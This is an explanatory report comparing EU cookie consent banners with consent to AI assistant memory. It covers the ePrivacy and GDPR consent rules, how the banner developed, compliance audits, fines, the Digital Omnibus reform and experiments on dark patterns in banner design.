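# Cookie consent banners as a precedent for consent to AI assistant memory

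## Cookies, assistant memory and what counts as consent

A cookie banner asks a website's visitors to accept or refuse cookies, small text files that let the site recognise a browser when it returns. EU law has been the basis for these requests for more than fifteen years. Under this approach, known as notice and consent, an organisation explains what it will do with people's data, and each person agrees or refuses. AI assistants such as ChatGPT are a new kind of case for this approach, because they carry information about their users from one conversation to the next and can infer things those users never stated.

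Cookie banners are the closest large-scale precedent for asking people to consent to AI assistant memory, but they are unpopular. In *Ban Cookie Banners* (2025), the law professor Kate Klonick argues that the EU should abolish them because they neither inform people nor limit what companies do with data. How much we can learn from them about assistants depends first on what cookies and assistant memory do, and on what counts as consent under EU law.

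### What a cookie does

HTTP, the protocol that browsers and websites use to exchange pages, keeps no memory of earlier requests. When a browser requests a second page, nothing in the protocol links that request to the first, so an online shop using HTTP alone cannot keep track of what a customer has put in the basket.

The cookie solves the problem by letting the shop's server recognise a returning browser. On a first visit, the browser's request carries no cookie, so the server generates a long random string and sends it with the page as a cookie. The browser saves the string and returns it with every later request to that shop. When the visitor adds a kettle to the basket, the server writes "kettle" next to the string in its own database. On the next page, it looks up the string and shows the basket with the kettle in it. The cookie usually doesn't contain the basket's contents. Browsers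 need only support cookies of up to 4,096 bytes, but the record on the server can grow to any length.

The European Commission distinguishes session cookies, which the browser deletes when the visitor quits, from persistent cookies, which stay on the computer. It also separates first-party cookies, which the visited site sets and only that site can read, from third-party cookies, which come from outside services that the site uses.

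Third-party cookies made the technology controversial. Suppose a shop and a newspaper both sell advertising space through the same company. When someone looks at kettles on the shop's site, the page fetches an advert from the company's server, which sends a cookie with it. Later, the same person opens a newspaper article about back pain. That page also fetches an advert from the company, so the browser returns the cookie, and the company can see which page the request came from. Its log now links both page visits to the same identifier. Mozilla's *Third-party cookies* describes how servers can combine information from different sites in this way. Over thousands of sites, the log becomes a browsing history, which the company can use to guess at interests, income or health that the person never disclosed to it, and to choose adverts to match.

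### What assistant memory is

Assistant memory is any function by which an AI assistant uses information from earlier conversations in later ones. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes two main forms. Saved memories are written entries about the user, which the user can read and delete. Chat-history recall draws on the past conversations themselves. For example, in OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, someone who once mentioned liking Thai food later asks what to have for lunch, and ChatGPT may take the remark into account. Depending on the plan and region, memory can also use files and connected apps such as Gmail. Telling the assistant something does not change the underlying language model. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (2026), by the lawyers Setu Loomba and Brenda Leong, explains that the application keeps notes and supplies the relevant ones to the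 model with the new message, so a request for dinner ideas may bring up an old note about a gluten allergy.

### The conditions for consent, tried on one banner

Two EU laws govern cookie banners. One is the cookie rule, the third paragraph of *Article 5 Confidentiality of the communications* in the ePrivacy Directive. It requires a site to get consent before storing or reading information on a user's device, with two exemptions: cookies that serve only to transmit a communication, and cookies strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. The second exemption covers the basket cookie but not the advertising company's cookie.

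The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which governs the processing of personal data generally, sets the standard for valid consent. Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person. An online identifier can be enough to make someone identifiable, so a random string in a cookie may qualify even without a name attached. The regulation defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of the person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. The European Data Protection Board explained each of these terms in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) and confirmed that they apply to cookies too.

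The website of the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate laws, offers a convenient specimen. A visitor who opens the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), a press release about changes to these very laws, meets a banner. It explains that necessary cookies support essential features and that, with the visitor's permission, the Council will use others to produce "aggregated, anonymous data" about browsing and behaviour on the site. There is a link to a cookies page, and there are two buttons: "I accept all cookies" and "I accept only necessary cookies". On the Council of the EU's own list, the necessary cookies do such things as store the visitor's language and keep out malicious bots, while the optional ones come from two analytics tools, Piano Analytics and Hotjar. (Strictly, a separate regulation covers the EU's own institutions. The banner serves here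 as a worked example and not as a test of whether the Council obeys the law.)

Consent is freely given only if the person can refuse without losing out. The Board considers consent invalid when a site hides its pages until the visitor clicks "accept" (a cookie wall), or when a photo-editing app will not run unless users hand over their location for advertising. The Council's banner does well here because its second button refuses in one click and nothing in its wording makes access to the press release depend on the answer. But the Council is a public authority, and people can seldom say no to public authorities, so the Board thinks such bodies should normally rely on something other than consent. It allows exceptions where refusal does not deprive the citizen of a core service, such as a municipality's optional email list about roadworks. Visitor statistics seem to fall under this exception.

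Two of the Board's examples show how much a user can lose by withdrawing consent before the loss counts as a detriment. In the first, a lifestyle app asks for access to the phone's motion sensor, which it does not need to work. When the user later withdraws permission, the app works only in part. The Board counts this as a detriment, so the original consent was never valid. In the second, a fashion retailer may go back to sending general discounts once a customer withdraws permission for tailored ones, because the customer has lost only an extra. Switching off an assistant's memory could plausibly resemble either case.

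In practice, "specific" consent means asking one question per purpose. On the Board's reading, a retailer does not get valid consent if it makes a single request to email its customers offers and to share their details with other companies in its group, because those are two purposes. The Council asks about one optional purpose, statistics, and a single answer can cover both analytics tools because they serve that same purpose. But the Council also promises in the banner to use the data to improve the visitor's experience. In a 2013 opinion that the Board quotes, the EU's data protection authorities gave "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague. Because consent is tied to a specific purpose, the Council would have to ask again if it later wanted to use its statistics cookies for advertising.

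To give informed consent, a visitor has to know at least who wants the data, for what purpose, what kind of data it is, and that consent can be withdrawn. The Board adds automated decisions and risky transfers abroad where relevant. On the Council's site, the first three are easy to find in the banner, but the fourth is only implied by a link "to change your settings". The analytics tools are named one layer down, on the cookies page. The Board would accept this if the companies behind the tools only process data on the Council's behalf. It is much more doubtful about notices that leave the purpose itself to a second layer.

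Clicking "I accept all cookies" is an unambiguous, affirmative act, unlike leaving a pre-ticked box as it is, staying silent, scrolling or continuing to use the site. A visitor who ignores the banner has not consented, so the default must be no optional cookies, and the site must hold back analytics cookies until the visitor accepts them. To check whether a site does this, someone has to inspect what the browser sends and stores, because the banner's wording can't show it.

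The banner looks weakest on withdrawal, which the GDPR requires to be as easy as giving consent. Agreeing takes one click, but withdrawing means following the link to the cookies page and changing the settings there. The Irish presidency of the Council of the EU's *Manage cookies*, on a sister site with the same refusal button and analytics tools, puts the opt-out at the bottom of the page. The Board does not require the same action for giving and withdrawing consent, and either route is far better than its example of a breach, a festival that accepts consent online but withdrawals only by telephone during office hours. Still, it is hard to call searching through a settings page as easy as clicking once.

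When a person withdraws consent, the organisation must stop the processing that relied on it and delete the data, unless it has another lawful reason to keep them. Processing done before the withdrawal stays lawful. In any dispute, the organisation must prove that the person consented.

### Processing without consent, profiling and special-category data

Consent is only one of the six legal bases on which the GDPR allows organisations to process personal data. The other five are:

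- contract, where the processing is necessary to deliver what the person has signed up for, as a shop needs an address to send a parcel;
- legal obligation, such as keeping records for the tax office;
- vital interests, typically a medical emergency;
- a task in the public interest or the exercise of official authority;
- legitimate interests, where the organisation or a third party has a good reason for the processing and the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh it.

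Legitimate interests is the basis companies turn to most readily when they would rather not ask for consent. The organisation initially weighs the interests itself, and the person has a right to object but need not be asked in advance. An organisation must choose its basis before it starts processing data. The Board rules out switching to legitimate interests later because the consent turned out to be defective. Organisations have no such choice for cookies outside the two exemptions, since the cookie rule requires consent whatever basis the GDPR might otherwise offer.

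Profiling is defined as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, in particular to analyse or predict their work performance, economic situation, health, preferences, interests, reliability, behaviour or movements. Storing a language setting in a cookie is not profiling, because it doesn't evaluate the person. The advertising company is profiling when it infers from its log that someone is interested in back treatments, whether or not the inference is right.

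The GDPR prohibits the processing of special-category data unless one of ten exceptions applies. The category covers data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, and it requires an express statement, such as ticking "yes" beside a sentence that names the data and the purpose. Contract and legitimate interests are not among the exceptions. In one of the Board's examples, a maker of prescription ski goggles needs the customer's eye prescription to fill the order but must still obtain explicit consent. The gluten allergy in an assistant's notes is also health data, so a casual conversation about dinner can produce special-category data.

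### Who makes and enforces the rules

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The European Parliament, elected by citizens, and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, amend the proposal and must agree on a text. The Digital Omnibus, a package that would change both the GDPR and the cookie rule, is halfway through this process, and the present rules stand until the institutions agree. The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council wants to keep the existing definition of personal data. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects Parliament's position in February 2027, followed by negotiations between the three institutions.

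Enforcement is mostly national. Each member state has an independent data protection authority, such as the CNIL in France, which handles complaints, investigates and can impose fines. The European Data Protection Board brings these authorities together and issues guidelines to help them interpret the GDPR consistently. The guidelines are influential but do not bind the courts. The EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which answers questions from national courts, has the final say on what EU law means. The GDPR applies directly in every member state, but the ePrivacy Directive works through national laws, so the details of the cookie rule, and sometimes the authority that enforces it, differ from country to country.

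### Why compare the two

Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Memory as cookies?*, list four functions that cookies and assistant memory share: recognising the user, personalising the service, keeping it continuous between visits, and analysing behaviour over time. They also argue that memory stored on a user's own device already falls under the cookie rule. Both technologies can support advertising, which has long been the main use of third-party cookies and which Zhang and Zhu raise as a prospect for memory.

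Consent to cookies or assistant memory can also be poorly informed. The Board conceded in 2020 that people who face many consent requests a day stop reading them, a tendency usually called consent fatigue. Assistants may ask less often than websites do, but it is harder for users to foresee what they are agreeing to. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who wants a bakery for a friend fond of sponge cake, and a memory system that wrongly concludes the user is no longer allergic. The advertising company in the earlier example also relied on inference. In both cases, people agree to data collection before anyone knows what conclusions it will lead to.

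## How the EU cookie rule produced the banner, and how well sites obeyed it

The EU cookie rule forbids optional cookies without consent. No EU law requires a banner, and a site that sets no optional cookies doesn't need one. Banners spread because lawmakers, regulators and judges tightened the rule in stages between 2002 and 2019, and from 2009 onwards adding a notice to the page was the easiest change a site could make while keeping its cookies.

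### From a right to refuse to a duty to ask

Cookies began to alarm the press around 1996. Klonick, following Meg Leta Jones's history *The Character of Consent* (2024), notes that the Commission's early drafts of the ePrivacy Directive did not mention cookies. In 2000 a Dutch member of the European Parliament proposed to prohibit cookies without the user's "prior explicit, well-informed and freely given consent", which is very close to what EU law now requires.

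Advertisers campaigned against the amendment under the slogan "save the cookies". They argued that cookies were essential to online commerce, which European governments badly wanted. This argument was sound for shopping-basket cookies but much weaker for advertising companies' cookies, and the amendment covered both. Under the 2002 compromise, a site could set cookies if it gave users clear and comprehensive information about the purposes and offered them the right to refuse, so a user who did nothing was treated as having permitted the cookie. Sites could plausibly comply with a paragraph in the privacy policy and some advice on browser settings, so they had little reason to interrupt users.

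In 2007 Google agreed to buy DoubleClick, the world's largest ad-tracking network, for $3.1 billion, and AOL, Yahoo, Microsoft and the advertising group WPP bought competitors. The deals drew attention to what these networks collected, and the EU amended the rule in 2009. A site may now store or read information on a user's device only if the user "has given his or her consent", unless the exemption for transmission or for strictly necessary cookies applies.

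It was unclear whether this changed anything. In an addendum of November 2009, the Council recorded an assurance that people would go on consenting as before, by not using their right to refuse. The national data protection regulators disagreed. Their joint advisory body, the Article 29 Working Party (forerunner of the European Data Protection Board), concluded in 2010 that sites needed "clear notice and effective consent", and in 2011 that consent had to come before the cookie. Klonick describes this as a unilateral change of meaning, but the wording favours the regulators, because "has given" consent implies an action taken beforehand.

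Because the directive works through national laws, countries applied it differently. The United Kingdom at first accepted implied consent, while the Netherlands pressed for a stricter opt-in. A site with visitors in both countries could build a version for each or one version for everybody. The advertising industry settled on a single formula: a prominent notice, an assumption that staying on the site meant consent, a way to control all but the necessary cookies, and a page explaining the cookies.

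The early cookie banner was typically a strip with a notice that visitors agreed to cookies by continuing to browse. Because agreeing took no action, sites could go on setting the same cookies for nearly all their visitors.

### How the banner got its buttons

When the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018, its stricter definition of consent immediately applied to every cookie banner in the EU, because the cookie rule takes its definition of consent from general data protection law. Sites now needed a click, since continuing to browse no longer counted as agreement. The maximum fine for violations also rose to 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

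In 2019 the EU Court of Justice ruled on an online lottery run by Planet49, which showed entrants a pre-ticked box agreeing to advertising cookies. The Court held that leaving the box ticked is not consent. It also held that the cookie rule applies whether or not the information on the device is personal data. German regulators had already rejected pre-ticked boxes (Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues, 2024, *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*).

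In 2017 the Commission proposed replacing the directive with an ePrivacy Regulation, which would have applied directly in every member state, as the GDPR does. Parliament and the national governments never agreed on a text, and the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The 2009 wording therefore stayed in force, combined with a 2018 definition of consent that did not exist when the wording was drafted.

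By this point a site using optional cookies had few ways left to comply. It must get consent before setting the first such cookie, which is normally set when the first page loads and the site has no information about the visitor. It must also explain its purposes, get an answer and be able to prove that answer later. A box on top of the page meets all these requirements, while an email or an account setting would come too late.

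Consent management platforms, companies such as OneTrust and Cookiebot, made it even easier for sites to add a banner by providing ready-made ones that a site can adjust. In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) found such platforms on 11.6% of the European sites they studied in 2018 and on 40.29% in 2024. IAB Europe, an association of the online advertising industry, wrote the Transparency and Consent Framework, a common standard for how these platforms operate and pass on the visitor's answer (*Intractable Cookie Crumbs*, 2025).

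Many sites would have lost income every day if they had given up advertising cookies. A banner needed only a subscription or a few hours' work from the site, and visitors spent their own time dealing with it. According to Klonick, multinational companies used one banner worldwide because it was cheaper than making separate versions for different regions. By 2019, people far outside the EU were clicking on the banners too.

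### What triggers the rule, and what escapes it

The cookie rule applies whenever information is stored or read on a device, so the purpose matters only for the exemptions. Suppose one newspaper stores a random string on each reader's device to count how many readers come back each week, and another lets an advertising company store one to link each reader's visits across thousands of sites. Both newspapers must ask for consent first, because neither string is strictly necessary to provide what the reader requested.

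Suppose an online pharmacy analyses its own order records and concludes that a customer is probably short of money. The cookie rule does not apply, because the analysis neither stores data on the customer's phone nor reads data from it. The GDPR does apply, but the pharmacy might be able to rely on legitimate interests instead of asking for consent. A company that used the customer's device to build an equally detailed profile would have to show a banner.

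This trigger makes a breach easier to prove. A regulator only has to find an optional cookie set without consent. It need not prove that a profile exists, that it hurt anyone or, since the Planet49 ruling, that the data are personal. The drawback is that users see much the same question about harmless and invasive uses. A single click often has to give consent under two laws, to the cookie under the cookie rule and to the advertising profile under the GDPR.

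Klonick argues that banners regulate the wrong thing, because advertisers have moved on from cookies. Her examples are device fingerprinting (recognising a device by its combination of settings), profiling across sites, and real-time bidding, in which advertisers compete for a space while the page loads. She is only partly right about the rule, because fingerprinting usually involves reading information from the device, which can trigger the rule just as a cookie does. Her criticism is stronger for the profiling and bidding that happen on companies' servers, which the rule does not cover.

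### What sites did with the answer

Many early banners gave people no way to refuse cookies. Dimova and colleagues tracked how this changed by replaying archived copies of 11,364 sites from 30 European countries, at 25 points between September 2018 and September 2024. They found a banner throughout that period on 2,479 of the sites. Only 73 of these (2.94%) let people both accept and refuse in 2018, compared with 760 (30.66%) in 2024.

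The share of banners with a reject option varied widely by country. In September 2024, it was 60.61% for Danish banners and 14.12% for Bulgarian ones. The trend is more reliable than the percentages, because archived pages are often incomplete. In a check on 500 sites, the software detected only 53.2% of the banners researchers found by hand.

Three audits checked whether sites obeyed users' cookie choices. Célestin Matte, Nataliia Bielova and Cristiana Santos found ignored refusals on 5% of sites in 2020, and Bouhoula and colleagues found them on 65.4% in 2024. In *When the Abyss Looks Back*, Singh, Jin and Kim (2026) found them on 23% of the EU sites where they found a banner. Each team counted something different, so these figures don't show a rise followed by a fall.

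For *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, Matte, Bielova and Santos examined about 1,400 banners from a crawl of roughly 28,200 sites. All the banners used IAB Europe's framework, which stores the visitor's answer in a record that advertising companies can consult. The researchers checked whether that record matched the visitor's choice. According to Bouhoula and colleagues, Matte's team found that 10% of sites recorded consent before the visitor had answered, and 5% recorded it after a refusal.

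Bouhoula's team examined the cookies set by 97,090 sites, which they took from lists of the 10,000 most popular in each of 15 countries and visited from German internet addresses. Their crawler, a program that opens pages automatically, found the banner, translated it if necessary and classified its buttons. It then separately tested accepting, refusing, closing the banner, saving the default settings and doing nothing. Each time, it opened further pages at random, scrolled to the bottom and recorded the cookies.

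A machine-learning model separated cookies for analytics or advertising from the rest. To avoid false alarms, the researchers counted a site only if it set at least two of them. These were the main results:

| What the crawler found | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Analytics or advertising cookies, but no banner | 32.0% | 64,828 sites with such cookies |
| An accept button, but no reject button | 56.7% | 33,431 sites with an accept button |
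| Such cookies before the visitor had chosen | 73.4% | 48,843 sites with a banner |
| Such cookies after the visitor had refused | 65.4% | 16,231 sites with a reject button |
| Such cookies after the visitor had closed the banner | 77.5% | 4,974 sites with a close button |

Bouhoula and colleagues checked 500 sites by hand and found that about nine in ten of the crawler's reports of ignored refusals were correct. The crawler also missed more than a third of the real cases, so its missed violations far outnumbered its false reports. Because the study put analytics and advertising in one category, the 65.4% includes both sites that kept counting their own visitors after a refusal and sites that kept sending data to an advertising network. Both kinds of site probably broke the rule, but most people would mind the second much more.

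Bouhoula and colleagues also repeated the test on the kind of site that Matte, Bielova and Santos had studied. Of 2,548 sites that used the industry framework and had a reject button, 81.9% had analytics or advertising cookies after a refusal. The samples and years differ, but the researchers think the difference in method could explain the gap between 5% and 81.9%. If so, a banner can record a refusal correctly while other parts of the same site set cookies as if the visitor had accepted.

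Singh and colleagues collected more recent data, from January to October 2025, but on far fewer banners. They sampled 14,000 sites: 10,000 of the most visited worldwide, 2,000 from the EU and 2,000 from the United States. Their software extracted about 1,960 banners, 838 of them in the EU sample. It recorded cookies when the page loaded and again after each choice, waiting 30 seconds after a refusal to catch any set late. In the EU sample, 44% of sites set cookies before consent and 23% still set them after a refusal.

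The 23% is a share of all EU sites with a banner, including any that offered no way to refuse, so it understates the problem compared with Bouhoula's figure. Some of the software's other results are also doubtful. It found no highlighted accept buttons in any sample, although Bouhoula's crawler had found accept and refuse buttons in different styles on two thirds of the sites that showed both on the first screen.

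Singh's team tested whether people could withdraw consent, which the earlier audits had left out. On 358 of the 838 EU sites (42%), the software found no way to do so. On another 275 it found a way but classed it as too hard, for example because withdrawing took more clicks than agreeing or because the first screen did not say that withdrawal was possible. The test is strict, and the Council of the EU's banner would probably fail it too.

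All of these researchers worked without the sites' cooperation, which was possible because the browser receives the cookies. Anyone can click "reject" and then check the browser's list of cookies. Bouhoula's team crawled 300 sites an hour on a consumer-grade PC, a rate at which the whole sample would take about two weeks. Dimova and colleagues could even inspect banners from six years earlier. But a browser shows only that a company can recognise the visitor, not what the company has concluded about them, and none of the audits tried to find that out.

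### Complaints and fines

Private groups used this visibility before many regulators did. In May 2021 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb wrote to the owners of 500 sites about problems with their OneTrust banners, before filing formal complaints. Dimova and colleagues report that 42% of the sites had fixed the problems by August. In their own data, the share of OneTrust banners with a reject option rose from 33.33% in March 2021 to 47.47% in December 2022.

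The French regulator, the CNIL, has imposed the heaviest fines. Dimova and colleagues counted 43 French cookie cases with €645 million in fines, and 74 Spanish cases with €37 million. In the best-known decision, of 31 December 2021, the CNIL fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because refusing cookies on their sites was harder than accepting them. Google then redesigned its banner for the whole EU.

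Other French sites seem to have responded. Dimova and colleagues found that 16.08% more of them complied by March 2022, and another 21.69% by September. They found no comparable increase after the CNIL published its recommendation on cookies in January 2020, or when the grace period for following it ended in March 2021.

Across countries, however, guidance looks more effective than punishment. The correlation between reject options and published guidance was 0.62, against 0.42 for the number of enforcement cases. With only about two dozen countries in the comparison, neither figure can establish a cause. Slovakia reached 42.74% with no recorded cases or guidance of its own, perhaps because companies there copied what they did elsewhere. (Toubiana, the study's second author, works at the CNIL, so the finding that regulators matter comes partly from a regulator.)

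The largest fines came in September 2025. The CNIL's *Cookie regulation* (2025) announced penalties of €325 million for Google and €150 million for the fashion retailer Shein, as part of a programme that began with guidelines in 2019. Privacy Laws & Business' *CNIL fines Google €325 million and Shein €150 million* explains that Google's fine covered both cookies set without valid consent when people created Google accounts and adverts inserted between emails in Gmail. The Hacker News' *Google Fined $379 Million by French Regulator for Cookie Consent Violations* (2025) adds that the sign-up process had encouraged users to choose cookies for personalised adverts over those for generic ones.

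Shein had set advertising cookies without consent. It has since changed its systems, though it also planned to appeal.

The CNIL gave Google six months to comply. After that, according to Lewis Silkin's *When the cookie crumbles* (2025), each of the two Google companies involved would owe €100,000 per day of delay. A year's delay would cost each company €36.5 million, much less than the fine.

Enforcement seems to have led sites to add reject buttons, but evidence that it made the buttons work is harder to find. Bouhoula and colleagues compared popular and obscure sites from a March 2023 list, compiled more than a year after the Google and Facebook decision. Among sites with analytics or advertising cookies, 24.4% of the most popular group had no banner, compared with 55.8% of the least popular. But among sites that offered a reject button, the popular ones ignored refusals more often, in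 70.1% of cases compared with 57.2%. The researchers call this a façade of compliance. Every visitor can see that a button is missing, but someone has to check the cookies to find out whether a site ignored a refusal.

### The reform now under way

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* lists fewer cookie banners and letting users answer them in one click among its aims. The Commission wanted to move the consent rules for cookies from the ePrivacy Directive into the GDPR and to make sites obey privacy choices that browsers send automatically. The Council has rejected both ideas. Its rejection of the browser signal followed what *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) describes as intensive lobbying.

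The member states' ambassadors failed to agree on 7 October 2026 and succeeded on 21 October. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, identifies the result as document 14756/26, a text of 179 pages. It keeps the cookie rule in the directive, with the same trigger, and lists six purposes for which a site would need no consent. Cornelißen sets out the conditions:

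- transmitting a communication;
- providing a service that the user has explicitly requested, including its functions;
- measuring the site's own audience, if the results are anonymous and aggregated and nobody shares the data, combines them with outside data or uses them for anything else;
- measuring the audience of a media service, with pseudonymised data (data that identify a person only in combination with further information) and no tracking beyond that service;
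- keeping the service or the user's device secure;
- measuring contextual advertising, which means adverts matched to the page on display, without profiling or data from other sites.

The first two largely restate the present exemptions. The third could make many simple banners unnecessary, quite possibly including the Council's own, which concerns only visitor statistics. The last would let a newspaper count how many readers of an article about back pain saw the mattress advert beside it. An advertising company would still need those readers' consent to recognise them on other sites.

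Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects some banners to disappear but tracking to become somewhat easier. How much easier would depend on enforcement, which would differ from that of the old rule because several exemptions in the Council's text depend on what a site does with the data afterwards. A crawler can find an audience-measurement cookie but cannot detect whether the site later combines the data with another company's records. Regulators would have to ask the site or inspect its systems. The Council wants the data protection authorities to supervise the cookie rule in every country, which should at least make it clear who would carry out inspections.

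Where banners remain, the Council wants people to be able to refuse with one click. After a refusal, a site would have to wait at least four months before asking again for the same purpose. The Commission had proposed six months, and Germany argued for three, with exceptions. Someone who refuses cookies on 50 sites and keeps visiting them could get up to 150 repeat requests a year with a four-month wait, compared with 100 with six months and 200 with three. People who regularly delete all their cookies could get more, because sites usually store the answer in the browser. Deleting the cookies also deletes the refusals, so the banners will probably reappear.

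Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and Parliament is expected to adopt its own in February 2027. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that the camps in Parliament still disagreed widely in early October. As of 17 November 2026, netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page had not reported that Parliament had reached a position. Under the Council's text, member states would have 24 months after the reform enters into force to change their national laws, so even with quick negotiations, some visitors might not get the new cookie rules until 2029 or later.

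## What experiments show about the choices people make on banners

The audits described so far used software to click on banners. To learn how people respond, researchers show different designs to comparable groups and compare their choices. Several teams have done this since 2018, and all found that design can change what people choose. They disagree about which designs matter most, and their results don't establish what people would choose if nobody steered them.

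### How a banner steers the answer

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people towards a choice they might not otherwise make. Suppose a newspaper wants its readers to accept advertising cookies. It has at least five ways to push them:

- Obstruction makes one answer harder to give than it needs to be. The first screen has an "Accept all" button, but readers must open "Manage options" to refuse.
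- Visual emphasis makes one answer stand out. Both buttons are on the first screen, but "Accept all" is bright blue and "Reject all" is pale grey.
- Ordering puts the preferred answer where people look first, with "Accept all" at the top of a column of three buttons.
- Preselection fills in the answer in advance. The box beside "personalised advertising" already has a tick in it, so a reader who just presses "Save" agrees to the adverts.
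- Wording makes one answer sound better or the other one worse. The refusal button reads "No, I don't care about quality journalism".

All five can also push people towards refusing. Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021), in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, call such designs "bright patterns".

The law is clearest on pre-ticked boxes, which the EU Court of Justice rejected in the Planet49 case, and on making cookies harder to refuse than to accept, for which the CNIL fined Google and Facebook. Both practices were common in September 2019, when Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues examined banners from five leading consent management platforms on 680 popular UK sites for *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*. Half of the sites had no "reject all" button, and 56.2% pre-ticked optional boxes. Only 11.8% met three minimum conditions: consent took a deliberate action, refusing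 was as easy as accepting, and no optional box was pre-ticked.

### Ticked boxes and missing buttons

Utz, Degeling and colleagues ran the largest experiment, reported in *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), on a German shopping site between November 2018 and March 2019. They showed each of 82,890 visitors one of several banners and recorded how the visitor responded. The visitors had no reason to behave unusually, because they heard about the study only after they answered or ignored the banner. The site also acted on their answers.

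The first 14,135 visitors saw the same banner in one of six positions. When it was in the bottom left corner, 37.1% of visitors clicked on it, compared with 2.9% when it was a thin bar across the top. The researchers suspect that the corner box covered text people wanted to read, in which case many visitors clicked only to uncover the text. A small follow-up survey supports this. Of the 61 respondents who had clicked on a banner, 44 said they did so because it annoyed them, and only 11 said they wanted to protect their privacy.

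An experiment on another 36,530 visitors tested preselection, among other things. Some of them saw a list of purposes, such as statistics and marketing, with a box beside each. Among those who accepted or declined everything, 83.55% accepted when the site had ticked the boxes in advance, and 0.16% when the boxes were empty. Cookiebot's records of about three million answers on 2,000 other sites show a similar gap, 98.84% against 5.59%. Two groups of visitors to the same shop can't have differed that much in their views on tracking. Most people submitted the form as they found it, so neither percentage is good evidence of what they wanted.

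The remaining 32,225 visitors saw banners that varied in wording. Whether the text mentioned "cookies" or "your data" made little difference, and adding a link to the privacy policy had no significant effect.

Nouwens and colleagues tested how banner design affects acceptance, though with only 40 people, all living in the United States. Participants installed a browser extension that added a banner to every fourth page they opened. Each person answered eight designs four times, which gave 1,280 answers. Removing "reject all" from the first screen raised acceptance by 22 percentage points when the banner blocked the page and by 23 when it did not. Listing individual advertising companies on the first screen lowered acceptance by 20 points, and listing purposes by about 9.

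In 93.1% of cases, participants never left the first screen, and only 17 of the 1,280 answers selected particular purposes or companies. On the UK sites that Nouwens and colleagues surveyed, the descriptions of the companies averaged 7,985 words, which would take about 32 minutes to read.

After the experiment, the researchers showed each participant a chart of their own answers. Eleven at least somewhat disagreed that the answers matched their ideal settings. Some blamed the number of pop-ups, and others had feared that a site would stop working if they refused. The participants were mostly young and university-educated, and many came from a computer science mailing list, so they probably understood banners better than most people.

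### The habit of agreeing

Graßl and colleagues expected dark patterns to raise acceptance. They asked 228 people in the United Kingdom to judge the visual design of eight mock-up news sites. Each site opened with a consent banner that used a different combination of preselection, visual emphasis and obstruction, including one with none of them. Participants consented in 93.8% of cases, which left little room for an increase, and only 4% of them ever varied their answer. None of the three patterns had a clear effect.

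The banners had not mentioned any benefit of agreeing. The researchers suggest that years of banners had conditioned people to agree, partly because many sites used to let people in only if they agreed. This may explain why obstruction had a large effect on Nouwens's participants and none here, since hiding the alternative changes little if nearly everyone accepts anyway.

In a second experiment, with 255 people, Graßl and colleagues reversed the same design patterns to favour refusal. Acceptance fell to 53.2%, and 36.1% of participants varied their answers. Preselecting "do not agree" doubled the odds of refusal, and hiding "agree" multiplied them by 2.5, while colour again had no clear effect.

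Participants misremembered 15.3% of their answers in the second experiment, compared with 2.6% in the first, and some had evidently refused without noticing. A bright pattern can protect people's data without necessarily making their choice more deliberate. In both experiments, participants felt slightly more in control when the banner hid one of the options, perhaps because "Manage options" sounds like control. Feeling in control is therefore poor evidence that a consent screen works.

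Visual emphasis seemed to have little effect in these early studies, but they were small or had not tested it properly. Bielova, Litvine and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test with 3,947 people in France, reported in *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions*. Staff of the CNIL helped choose the designs because the regulator recommended identical buttons but had no detailed rules about colour. Participants looked up product facts, such as a speaker's battery life, in three fictitious online shops and had to answer a banner in each.

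On the first two sites, each participant saw one of six designs:

- identical "accept" and "decline" buttons;
- no "decline" button on the first screen;
- "accept" highlighted;
- "decline" highlighted;
- buttons that spelled out the consequences, "Accept to be tracked" and "Continue without being tracked";
- buttons in traffic-light colours, with familiar warning and safety symbols.

Highlighting "decline" had a substantial effect, contrary to what Graßl's team had found. The two new designs, one with the consequences on the buttons and the other with traffic-light colours, had the strongest effects. So wording can matter a great deal if it is on the button, where even people in a hurry will see it.

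On the third site, everyone saw the same buttons, but the earlier designs still influenced their answers. Bielova and colleagues measured this only within a session of about seven minutes, so nobody knows how long the effect would last. Still, the result shows that a person's answer to a neutral banner can depend on the banners they saw before it.

### A week of ordinary browsing

In the most thorough experiment so far, the economists Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (*Designing Consent*, 2025) recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants installed Cookie Manager, a Chrome extension that showed its own banner the first time they visited a site during the study. If the site already had a banner, the extension replaced it and, where it could, passed the participant's answer to the site. But many American sites don't ask for consent, so some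 answers probably changed nothing.

Participants first visited 20 assigned sites, from Facebook to a little-known weather service, and then browsed as usual for a week. The main sample was 563 people, who gave about 23,700 answers.

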